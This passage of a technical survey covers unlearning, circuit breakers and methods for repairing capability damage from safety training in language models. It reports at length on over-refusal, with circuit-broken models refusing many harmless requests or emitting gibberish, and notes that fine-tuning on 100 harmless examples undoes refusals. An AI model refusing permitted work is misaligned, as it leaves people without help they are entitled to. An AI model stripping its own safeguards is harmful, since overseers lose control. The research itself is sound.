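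In the couch experiment, the model retrained without the deleted pictures recognised only 47.4% of them, so a loss down to that level was correct. Influence unlearning removed too little, since its model still recognised 70.6% of the deleted pictures. It also damaged nearby knowledge, and the model recognised far fewer of the retained couch pictures than it should have.

The boundary of hazardous knowledge is a policy decision, so a retrained model cannot show where it lies. Before removing the knowledge, a developer has to write down which neighbouring questions the model should still answer. Some of those may turn out to be inseparable from the hazard, because a dangerous procedure can consist largely of ordinary laboratory steps. Losing them might be justified, but the developer should then record the loss as one that the policy accepts. Otherwise any damage to the model's knowledge of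 virology can pass as an unavoidable part of making the model safe.

### Repeated requests

Developers rarely finish unlearning in one go. People ask for the deletion of their data at different times, and security teams discover new hazards. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that the loss of general performance per step is often well above 3%, and that a real service would probably face far more than 20 requests. Even a loss of 3% each time would add up:

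0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

After 20 requests, the model would have little more than half of its original performance. This assumes each request does the same proportional damage, but experiments suggest later requests can do more. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearning several sets in sequence with unlearning each one separately, at a similar level of forgetting. Unlearning them in sequence did more damage, and the gap widened with each request. Earlier requests had already weakened some of the material in later ones, so applying the full training to that material was excessive. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that a single removal by gradient ascent barely affected Llama-3-8B, while a sequence of removals caused a rapid decline after only 25 requests.

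A good result after the first unlearning request doesn't predict the results after later ones. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a model on four successive requests to forget news articles. With SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO, the model's score on retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. Adding a loss term that separates the internal states of forgotten and retained text kept the score almost level, at 0.423 after the first request and 0.410 after the fourth. With less weight on this term, the score started higher, at 0.473, but fell to 0.061. The stable version still became worse at forgetting, and its forgetting score dropped from 0.839 to 0.604 over the four requests.

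Other methods try to stop the losses from building up. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) limits each update so that it interferes less with earlier removals, and reports better general performance without weakening the forgetting. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU examples in five rounds, and its model stayed close to a retrained one on the forgotten material throughout, though five rounds is a short sequence.

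A developer can also avoid long sequences of unlearning rounds. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests collecting requests and handling them together when no retain data is available, because accuracy worsened with each separate round. Waiting may suit routine deletions, but it leaves a newly found hazard in the model. Another option, mentioned in the survey, is to unlearn the whole list each time. If the developer starts from the original weights each time, errors from earlier rounds can't accumulate. This takes more computing, but it is probably the better choice for safety teams, who update their lists less often than a service that handles public deletion requests.

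### Keeping the knowledge out or in a removable part

Instead of removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model, a developer can filter hazardous documents out of the training data. This produces the model that Yoon and colleagues use as their standard, one trained without the forget set. There is no forget update, so the damage to neighbouring subjects that Su and colleagues measured can't arise in the same way. The model can still lack harmless knowledge if the filter discards too much, or if the hazardous papers were also the best source on an ordinary technique. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous instructions that a user pastes into the conversation or a search returns.

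The main drawback is that the developer has to choose what to filter out before the most expensive stage of training. If the filter is too broad, the model needs further training on the missing texts, and if it is too narrow, the developer has to use unlearning to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains. Every user also gets the same gaps, so offering vetted biologists a fuller model means training another version.

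Removable parameters are meant to solve that last problem. During training, the developer lets hazardous documents change only a designated part of the network, then deletes that part from the public model and keeps it in the version for verified access. This is difficult, again, because subjects share features. Hazardous documents that nobody labelled will train the ordinary weights, so some of the knowledge will survive the deletion. The rest of the network may also come to depend on the removable part for harmless biology, in which case deleting it will make the model worse at that too. A small model trained on filtered data would make a good comparison for both problems.

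Of the three methods, only removal after training works on a finished model. It is much cheaper than retraining, and the developer keeps the original weights, which *The WMDP Benchmark* proposes offering to approved users. Removal may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls who can fine-tune it. The case for filtering is strongest when a developer plans to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them can try to uncover hidden knowledge with a little fine-tuning, but if filtering kept the model from learning it, they would have to find the hazardous material and teach it to the model themselves.

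## Using circuit breakers and checking what they disrupt

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, whereas a circuit breaker leaves the knowledge in place and interrupts the model when it starts to give a harmful answer. In the original tests from 2024, circuit breakers barely affected general ability. In later tests, models with circuit breakers refused more than a third of the harmless requests in some benchmarks. Both findings can be true because tests of general ability contain few harmless requests that are likely to trigger a circuit breaker.

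### How representation rerouting works

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation rerouting, the best-known kind of circuit breaker. The method needs two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a model without safeguards. The retain set contains text on which the model's internal states should stay the same. Zou and colleagues used ordinary conversations and the XSTest prompts for the retain set, and added some refusals for Llama-3-8B. Leaving out those refusals strengthened the protection but damaged general ability.

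The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights. At each step, the developer runs examples from both sets through the model with and without the adapter, and compares the internal states at two layers:

L_reroute = average of max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))) over the circuit breaker set

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖ over the retain set

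Here h_old is the state without the adapter and h_new is the state with it. The cosine of two states is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Two dimensions are enough to show what the first loss does, though real states have thousands. Suppose a harmful text originally produces the state (3, 4), which has length 5.

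| State with the adapter | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 25/25 = 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3), turned slightly | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3), at a right angle | 0/25 = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4), reversed | −25/25 = −1 | 0 |

Once the state is at a right angle to the original, turning it further doesn't lower the loss. Its length doesn't matter either, so (40, −30) also has a loss of 0. The retain loss is stricter because it also penalizes changes in length. If a harmless text's state moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the loss is 5 even though the direction is the same.

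In a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions are at right angles to the original one. RMU pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards one chosen random direction, while the circuit-breaker loss accepts any direction far enough from the original. It does not favour directions that would produce a polite refusal.

The total loss combines the two parts with weights that change during training:

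L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain

T is the total number of steps and t is the current step. For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on rerouting therefore fell from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on retention rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. This means harmless text has almost no protection at first and gains it gradually.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that circuit-breaking blocks an ability without erasing it, and that removing the adapter restores the model's earlier behaviour. A developer who keeps the adapter as a separate file can therefore make an unusually exact comparison, running the same model with the adapter on and off to see what the circuit breaker disrupts.

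### The original results

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate over ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. The models' general ability hardly changed.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (graded conversations, out of 10) | 8.05 → 8.00 | 7.60 → 7.53 |
| Open LLM (average of six tests) | 68.8 → 68.3 | 65.4 → 65.4 |
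| HellaSwag (one of those six) | 78.6 → 76.8 | 84.8 → 82.6 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage. It has about 10,000 questions, so a fall of around two points in both models is unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral's average doesn't show the fall at all because small gains on other tests cancel it out.

Zou and colleagues also measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

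| Model | Without circuit breaker | With circuit breaker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% (10 requests) | 3.4% (17 requests) | +1.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% (11 requests) | 6.2% (31 requests) | +4.0 points |

Mistral's increase could be due to chance, but Llama's refusals almost tripled. For comparison, the paper cites Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, which refused 20.6% of the same requests, but this isn't a matched comparison because Claude 3 Opus is a different model.

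XSTest can't settle the matter for these models because its prompts were in the retain set. A good score might only show that training had preserved the models' behaviour on those prompts.

### How a small average loss can hide a large failure

Llama's fall from 68.8 to 68.3 could mean that the model became very slightly worse at everything. It could equally mean that the model now fails completely on about 0.7% of the questions and does as well as before on the rest. If those questions all belonged to a subject that makes up 1% of the test, the model would now fail completely on about 73% of that subject.

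MT-Bench has the same problem. It averages the grades of 160 replies, so a single reply that drops from 8 to 1 lowers the score by about 0.04, which is nearly all of Llama's decline.

When a circuit breaker fires, the model often switches to meaningless text. This is acceptable if the request was harmful, but if it was harmless, the user gets nonsense with no explanation. With a clear refusal, people at least know that a safeguard stepped in and can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. Someone who gets nonsense may conclude that the model is broken, and a program that uses the model's output may pass the nonsense on. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, consider this gibberish a serious limit on the method's practical use.

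Common measurements can miss incoherent output. A search for refusal phrases doesn't detect nonsense, so Zou and colleagues also checked the perplexity of the circuit-broken models' replies. They combined the two checks into one refusal rate, so the table doesn't show how many of Llama's 31 failures were incoherent. Multiple-choice tests are even worse at detecting incoherence, because they may never require the model to write a sentence. When Le and colleagues tested a circuit-broken model, they got high scores from the answer choices alone, but its free-form text was largely incoherent.

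### Later tests on harmless requests

Soon after Zou and colleagues released their models, the research group Confirm Labs tested the Llama version on OR-Bench-80k, the full set of harmless prompts from which OR-Bench-Hard is drawn. According to its 2024 post *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

The online discussion of the post includes examples of false triggers. The model refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused when a person only mentioned that a neighbour dealt drugs and liked guns. This second reply was an ordinary refusal, so false triggers don't always produce gibberish, possibly because Llama's retain set included refusals.

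The model doesn't react only to bad words. Another commenter noted that it also refused a question about how to put one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains none. Someone else thought it acceptable to refuse suspicious-sounding prompts, such as one that asks how to install Python "without unauthorized access". Such prompts are probably rare in ordinary use, so the WildChat figures better indicate how often ordinary users would be affected. But a model that refuses more of everything that sounds dangerous will also refuse more attacks, so some of the gain in safety may come from a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to recognise harm.

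Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurements in *X-Boundary*. They trained circuit breakers on Zou and colleagues' single-message data, then added examples of attacks spread over several messages. These are the refusal rates on harmless OR-Bench prompts and scores on the MMLU knowledge exam.

| Model | No circuit breaker | Single-message data | Several-message data added | MMLU, first and last versions |
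|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0% | 14.3% | 36.0% | 68.3 → 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 6.7% | 34.0% | 74.3 → 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 18.0% | 55.0% | 60.0 → 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | Not reported | 32.0% | 80.1 → 79.6 |

Testing only on MMLU would have missed nearly all of the damage. On PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 13.7% to 26.0% and then to 52.0%. The model also refused 23.6% of XSTest prompts, although these were apparently still in the circuit breaker's retain set.

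The added data did improve protection. The success rate of one kind of several-message attack on Llama fell from 58.5% to 36.5% with the single-message data and to 16.5% with both. Circuit breakers also weren't clearly worse than ordinary refusal training on the same attacks. With refusal training, Llama refused fewer OR-Bench prompts (22.0%) but more OKTest prompts (42.3%, compared with 27.7% with circuit breakers).

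The 14.3% for Llama with single-message data is well below Confirm Labs' 38.5%. The two teams tested separately trained circuit breakers and may have drawn different prompts from OR-Bench, so neither figure represents the method in general. On two small DeepSeek reasoning models, the circuit breaker caused few extra refusals but gave little protection. One of the models answered 52.8% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 55.4% before the circuit breaker was added.

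All of these over-refusal tests used single prompts. No published study appears to have measured how circuit breakers affect long harmless conversations, and Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. This gap matters because the adapter affects how the model processes everything in its context. If a nurse asks about overdoses in the first message, that text is still in the context when the nurse asks about shift rotas in the thirtieth, and it isn't known whether this would make the later answer worse.

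### Fewer and clearer interruptions

According to *X-Boundary*, harmless requests on sensitive subjects trigger the circuit breaker because their internal states are mixed in with those of harmful requests. The paper's remedy has two parts. The first adds up to 500 such requests, with helpful answers, to the retain set. The second is a separation loss:

L_separate = average of max(0, cos(h_new(refusal), h_old(borderline)))

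The separation loss pushes the model's states for refusing harmful requests to a right angle with its states for harmless borderline requests. For Llama-3-8B, the extra examples lowered refusals on OR-Bench from 36.0% to 11.7%, and the separation loss lowered them further to 8.0%, the same rate as without a circuit breaker. Attack success stayed at 16.5%. However, the extra examples also came from OR-Bench, so this is the easiest test to improve on. Refusals on PHTest fell from 52.0% to 28.7%, which is still about twice the original rate.

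In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to replace the gibberish with refusals. They add a loss term that makes the states for harmful requests resemble one another. Some training examples pair those requests with refusals, and another term holds the states for these refusals in place, so the other states should move toward them. This makes the model's response more consistent, but a harmless request that the model mistakes for a harmful one still gets no answer.

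A simpler option is to monitor the model's internal states without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained a probe to detect harmful content in those states as the model writes. When the probe detects it, the system stops the answer and shows a refusal message. They set the probe's threshold so that it caused about as many WildChat refusals as the circuit breaker. For Llama-3-8B, attack success over five tests averaged 32.6% with neither safeguard, 6.8% with the better of two probes and 3.1% with the circuit breaker. The attacks weren't designed to fool the probe, so its real disadvantage may be larger. Some developers might accept weaker protection in exchange for a clear message whenever the system stops an answer.

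### What to test before use

The developer should send every test prompt to the model with the adapter on and off, and ask for full written answers. Reviewers should then sort the replies into at least four groups: helpful answers, coherent but wrong answers, clear refusals and incoherent text. They should read each reply to the end, because an answer can start well and become incoherent later. A perplexity check helps find such cases in a large sample, but unusual code or a rare language can also have high perplexity, so a person should check the flagged replies.

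The test prompts should include ordinary requests from real use and borderline ones from the fields the model will serve, such as toxicology or network security. None should come from the retain set or the collection it was drawn from. Each group should have its own results and enough prompts to reveal rare failures.

Long conversations need a separate test. Testers can write harmless conversations that mention a sensitive subject early, move on to something else and end with a question that has a checkable answer. Running each conversation again without the sensitive message shows whether that message caused any failure. Tasks in which the model operates other software should also be run from start to finish, since one incoherent step can ruin the rest.

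If the circuit breaker still causes gibberish on harmless requests, the developer can add a detector that stops the answer and shows a clear message, as Zou and colleagues suggest. The detector will make mistakes too, so it needs the same tests. The developer also has to rerun the attack tests after any change to the retain set, because *X-Boundary* found that adding more borderline examples tends to let more attacks through.

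## Preventing and repairing damage to the weights

A developer who keeps a circuit breaker in a separate adapter can remove it later. Most other safety training changes the model's weights, so the developer has to limit the damage during training or repair it afterwards. Several methods of both kinds have worked on models with fewer than 10 billion weights. But many repairs involve further fine-tuning, which can weaken the model's refusals. In one 2026 experiment, models that had refused every harmful test request answered more than half of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

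### Removing part of each safety update

Ordinary safety training, as in the Safety Tax experiment, follows the safety gradient even where that harms other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, restrict it with a method called orthogonal gradient projection (OGPSA). It resembles the projection step in SAVeR², which came from a different team, but it doesn't train the model on maths or coding tasks. It works in four steps:

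1. Take a small sample of ordinary tasks and compute the gradient of the model's loss on each kind. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of factual answers.
2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, called u₁, u₂ and so on.
3. Subtract from the safety gradient its component along each of these directions:

   g_projected = g_safety − Σⱼ (g_safety · uⱼ) uⱼ

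4. Update the weights with g_projected, and recompute the protected directions every few steps.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and the protected direction is (1, 0). The dot product is 3, so the method subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). With step size η, the full update would lower the safety loss by about 25η, and the projected update lowers it by about 16η. Protecting the ability therefore reduces the safety progress in that step by 36%.

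The subtraction removes any overlap, whether it would have harmed the protected ability or helped it. SAVeR² removes only the part that conflicts.

The protection holds only to first order, meaning it does not account for the curvature of the loss around the current weights. Suppose the loss on ordinary tasks is x + y², where x and y are the two weights and both start at 0. The gradient there is (1, 0), so the projected update changes only y. With η = 0.1, y moves by 0.4 and the loss rises by 0.16. With η = 0.01, the loss rises by only 0.0016, so smaller steps do far less damage, but still some. The larger step also changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, −0.8), so the protected direction is out of date.

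The experiments show this effect. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% before safety training and 1.57% after ordinary preference training. With projection, it scored 3.35% when the protected directions were recomputed every five steps and 1.50% when they were never recomputed.

The guarantee also covers only the abilities in the sample. The SimpleQA score was 1.94% with only the helpful answers as a reference and 3.17% with only the factual ones. In practice, protection can extend to abilities outside the sample. When 200 school maths problems replaced both reference sets during refusal training, the SimpleQA score was 3.44%, although maths problems contain no trivia. Perhaps refusal training makes ordinary answers of every kind less likely, so any ordinary answer helps identify the direction to avoid. A developer can't rely on this and should sample every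 ability that matters.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after refusal training on 10,000 harmful requests. StrongReject measures how safely a model responds to disguised harmful requests, and IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions.

| Training | Toxic WildChat requests refused | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 44.8% | 3.3% | 64.3% | 73.5% |
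| Refusal training | 64.2% | 90.5% | 0.8% | 57.3% | 72.0% |
| With OGPSA | 57.6% | 87.4% | 3.6% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| With 10,000 general examples added | 26.6% | 70.4% | 3.5% | 53.4% | 69.9% |
| Averaged with the original model | 45.6% | 66.7% | 2.2% | 61.7% | 72.6% |

OGPSA kept almost all of the ability shown here and most of the added safety. It did less well when Llama-3.1-8B went through refusal training followed by preference training. The model's IFEval score fell from 67.3% to 57.7% with projection and to 43.3% without it. The model also refused fewer toxic WildChat requests with projection (45.8%) than without it (59.4%).

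For Qwen with both kinds of training, OGPSA raised the paper's headline figure, the "average gain", from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure is harder to interpret because it averages each test's percentage change from the original score, so tests with very low original scores count the most. About 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from SimpleQA, where accuracy was 3.03% with OGPSA instead of 0.53%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the separate results.

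None of these results show whether OGPSA prevents over-refusal. The paper uses only the unsafe half of XSTest, on which every refusal counts as a success.

### Keeping a layer's outputs unchanged

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what each layer computes, much as Ronchetti's unlearning method does. Their method, NSPO, starts by running 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the original model. For each weight matrix W, it records the inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If training then changes W by Δ, the outputs for those inputs become

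(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

The outputs stay the same if ΔK = 0. To get close to this, NSPO multiplies each safety gradient by a projection matrix ÛÛᵀ. The columns of Û are the directions along which the recorded inputs have almost no component, and they span the "null space" in the method's name.

The same small case shows which outputs projection protects. Let one row of Δ be (3, 4) and the recorded input be (1, 0). Without projection, the output changes by 3. Projection turns the row into (0, 4), so the output doesn't change. For a similar input, (0.9, 0.1), projection reduces the change from 3.1 to 0.4. For (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the recorded input, the change is 4 with or without projection.

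In theory, this is a stronger guarantee than OGPSA's because it holds for updates of any size. If a layer's outputs don't change for a recorded text, the next layer receives the same inputs as before. In practice, the recorded inputs usually have a small component in every direction, so Niu and colleagues treat components below a chosen cut-off as zero. With a higher cut-off, the model became safer but lost more ability. Recording 2,000 examples instead of 500 left fewer directions free for safety training, so the model kept more ability but was less safe.

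NSPO uses reinforcement learning, with a safety classifier that rewards safe replies. The table compares it with two other methods. W-DOOR is an earlier safety-training method.

| Model and training | HarmBench attack success | SorryBench attack success | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 63.8% |
| Preference training on safety labels | 5.7% | 14.8% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
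| NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 70.3% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 71.7% |

On both models, the rival method improved safety on SorryBench slightly more than NSPO did, but it lowered school maths scores by 13 to 24 points, while NSPO didn't lower them at all. A better-matched comparison is the same reinforcement learning without the projection, which also made the models much safer but considerably damaged their general ability. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this damage, but much of the safety gain was lost.

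Over-refusal is again the main gap in the evidence. A classifier that rewards only safe replies will also reward a model for refusing everything, and the main results include no harmless requests that look harmful. Llama's ability scores fell most on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests, with its win rate dropping from 96.2% to 93.2%. Extra refusals could explain part of that drop, but the paper doesn't report them.

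### Averaging the old and new weights

If the damage is already done and the developer still has the old weights, the simplest repair is to average the two models:

W_mixed = (1 − α) W_before + α W_after

The model keeps all of the training's changes at α = 1 and none at α = 0. Averaging needs no data or further training, but it shrinks useful and harmful changes by the same factor. With α = 0.5, a change of (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 2), whereas projection would have left (0, 4).

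Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found this kind of merging to be the best of several remedies for the alignment tax. Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, a small early open model.

They also found that the layers differ. When they averaged only the first third of the model's 26 layers, both the alignment reward and the ability scores improved. Their explanation is that the early layers process basic features of language, which both kinds of task need. This led them to a layer-by-layer version with a separate ratio for each third of the model:

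Wₖ,mixed = (1 − αₖ) Wₖ,before + αₖ Wₖ,after, where (α₁ + α₂ + α₃) / 3 = α

A search picks the three ratios that give the highest alignment reward while keeping their mean fixed. More ratios allow a closer fit to the reward, but dividing the model into six or nine parts worsened its reading comprehension.

For Zephyr-7B, a chat model from 2023, the layer-by-layer version raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32%. Its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. These gains are small, and the models tested are now long out of date. The win rate also measures alignment by a judge's preference between answers, which doesn't show whether the model still refused harmful requests.

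The OGPSA experiments did measure that, and averaging looks less attractive there. Averaging recovered 57% of the SimpleQA loss and 63% of the IFEval loss, but lost about half of the StrongReject gain. This is roughly what to expect from moving halfway back to the old model.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and say that it doesn't reduce alignment. According to their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the changes made by training, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. A developer should try several values of α instead of adopting this one.

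### Spectral repair

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, try to separate the useful changes from the harmful ones. Like averaging, their method needs the weights from before and after training but no data. It takes the difference between the two versions of each weight matrix and splits it into simple patterns of different strengths, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

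W_after − W_before = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The repair assumes that a few strong patterns contain what the model was meant to learn, while the many weak ones are mostly random residue from training. The repaired matrix is the old matrix plus the strong patterns. For a square matrix, a pattern counts as strong if its strength sᵢ is more than about 2.858 times the median strength. If the strengths are 20, 9, 2, 1.5 and 1, the median is 2 and the threshold is about 5.7, so the repair keeps the first two patterns and discards the rest. The constant comes from random-matrix theory and is meant for matrices far larger than the one in this example.

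Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks each and tested the resulting 14 models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. The table compares the two repairs.

| Repair | Damage reversed | Other improvements kept | Score on the new task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral repair | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
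| Plain averaging | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |

Spectral repair's main advantage is that it kept more of the improvements. It had the better overall balance on six of the seven Qwen models, but averaging had the better balance on four of the seven Llama models and tied on two. Averaging also did slightly better on the worst single loss, where fine-tuning on medical questions had cut Qwen's GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. It reversed 92.3% of this loss, compared with 87.6% for spectral repair.

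All of this damage came from fine-tuning on tasks such as medical questions and word puzzles. None of the 14 models was fine-tuned for safety, so using spectral repair after safety training assumes that it would work there too. There is good reason to doubt this, because the method keeps whatever the training taught most strongly. If the unwanted refusals come from the same strong patterns as the wanted ones, the repair will keep both.

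Fine-tuning Qwen on WikiQA, a question-answering task, accidentally raised its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 2.8% to 15.6%. Spectral repair lowered the rate to 4.0%, which is mildly encouraging. In the medical version of Qwen, however, the repair lowered the refusal rate on harmful HarmBench requests to 91.5%, below the rates of both the fine-tuned model (99.5%) and the original (95.0%).

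The method is also useless for a typical low-rank adapter, which changes each matrix through perhaps 16 patterns and leaves the thousands of others at zero strength. The median strength is then zero, so the threshold is also zero and the repair removes nothing.

### Replaying earlier examples

Replay mixes examples of earlier behaviour into new training. A developer can replay general tasks during safety training to preserve the model's abilities, or replay safety examples during later training to preserve its refusals.

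The evidence for replaying general tasks is mixed. In the OGPSA experiments, adding 10,000 general examples restored the SimpleQA score but lowered IFEval further and greatly weakened safety. Training took about four hours, compared with three for OGPSA and less than two for plain refusal training. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pre-training text as alignment data, which beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common-sense questions or translation. Even the largest amount was only about 0.03% of the original training data, so many abilities probably had few examples or none. Replay seems to work better when the examples closely match what is at risk, as with the few hundred trigger-matched requests that corrected most over-refusal on maths problems.

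For replaying safety examples, the method of training on them matters a great deal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. To these they added the same 500 replay examples each time, 350 of them harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. The loss was

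L = L_task + β × L_replies + α × L_match

L_replies trains the model to give the supplied refusals and helpful answers. L_match trains it to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples. Setting α or β to zero turns off the corresponding term. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, OR-Bench-Hard refused | Llama, attack success | Llama, OR-Bench-Hard refused |
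|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching keeps the old model's behaviour, including its faults. Mistral remained easy to attack, and Llama still refused most of the harmless prompts. Training on the supplied replies is in effect another round of refusal training, and it too increased refusals of harmless prompts. The increase is hard to see on OR-Bench-Hard because Llama's refusal rate there was already high. On XSTest, Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.8% to 24.9%, compared with 4.5% after matching alone.

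A developer should therefore match the old model if its safeguards were good, and use supplied replies if they weren't. The mix of examples also matters. In two of the Mistral runs with both kinds of replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cut the share of harmful requests in the replay set from 70% to 50%. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

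None of this showed in the scores on the new tasks. Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, whether the final model refused 4% or 66% of the harmless prompts.

### How easily refusals break and return

Harmless training data can weaken refusals, as Cao and colleagues found, and a small amount is enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models to refuse, using about 10,000 examples, until neither answered any of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

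| Model | Measure | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tune, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example fine-tune. That few examples would hardly be enough to teach the models from scratch what to refuse, so some effect of the earlier training must have remained.

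Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing the knowledge behind them. They decoded the model's intermediate states on harmful requests and found that refusal words still became more likely from layer to layer, but words that open a helpful answer became even more likely. Starting Llama's reply with "I'm sorry" reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. In a Llama model whose refusal training had used only 256 examples, the same opening reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9%.

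Their other main result is only weak evidence of where the damage occurred. They copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But only a last rescaling and the conversion to words come after that layer, so copying its state is almost the same as copying the answer.

Knowledge didn't recover along with refusals. After 50 safety examples had restored Llama's refusals, its MMLU score was still only 28.1%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by another 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen. In the other recovery runs, with less refusal training or with adapters, BoolQ scores held steady or rose slightly. The paper didn't test whether the recovered models refused harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would also score 0% on attack success, and the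 replay experiments show how easily safety examples cause over-refusal.

The fine-tuning changed all the weights over five passes and lowered the MMLU score by 16 points after 100 examples, which suggests that gentler settings would do less damage. Training an adapter instead helped a lot at first. Llama's attack success was 11.0% after 100 examples, but it rose to 31.2% after 5,000. Selecting the harmless examples carefully helped less. In the full fine-tune, even the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety raised attack success above 50%.

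A repair therefore needs training data that includes some harmful requests paired with refusals, few training steps and, where possible, an adapter. If refusals still weaken, adding a few more safety examples will probably restore them, but this can also bring back the over-refusal that the repair was meant to fix.

### Choosing a repair

The choice of repair depends on whether the ability is withheld or lost, and on what the developer still has. To help tell whether it is lost, the developer can make the model reason at length or briefly train it on a few old examples. The developer should do this training on a copy of the model, since even 100 examples can break its refusals.

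| What is available | Ability withheld | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard in a separate adapter | Switch it off to confirm the cause, then retrain it with harmless examples like the refused requests | Switch it off, then retrain it with projected updates |
| Old weights and safety data | Start again from the old weights with matched harmless examples added | Start again from the old weights with OGPSA or NSPO |
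| Old weights only | Try averaging at several ratios | Compare averaging with spectral repair |
| Original data, but no old weights | Fine-tune on matched harmless examples and the harmful ones together | Replay examples of the lost ability and the harmful requests together |
| Only the damaged model | Collect harmless requests it refuses, write helpful answers, and add some refusals of harmful requests | Teach the ability again with new examples and some refusals, or replace the model |

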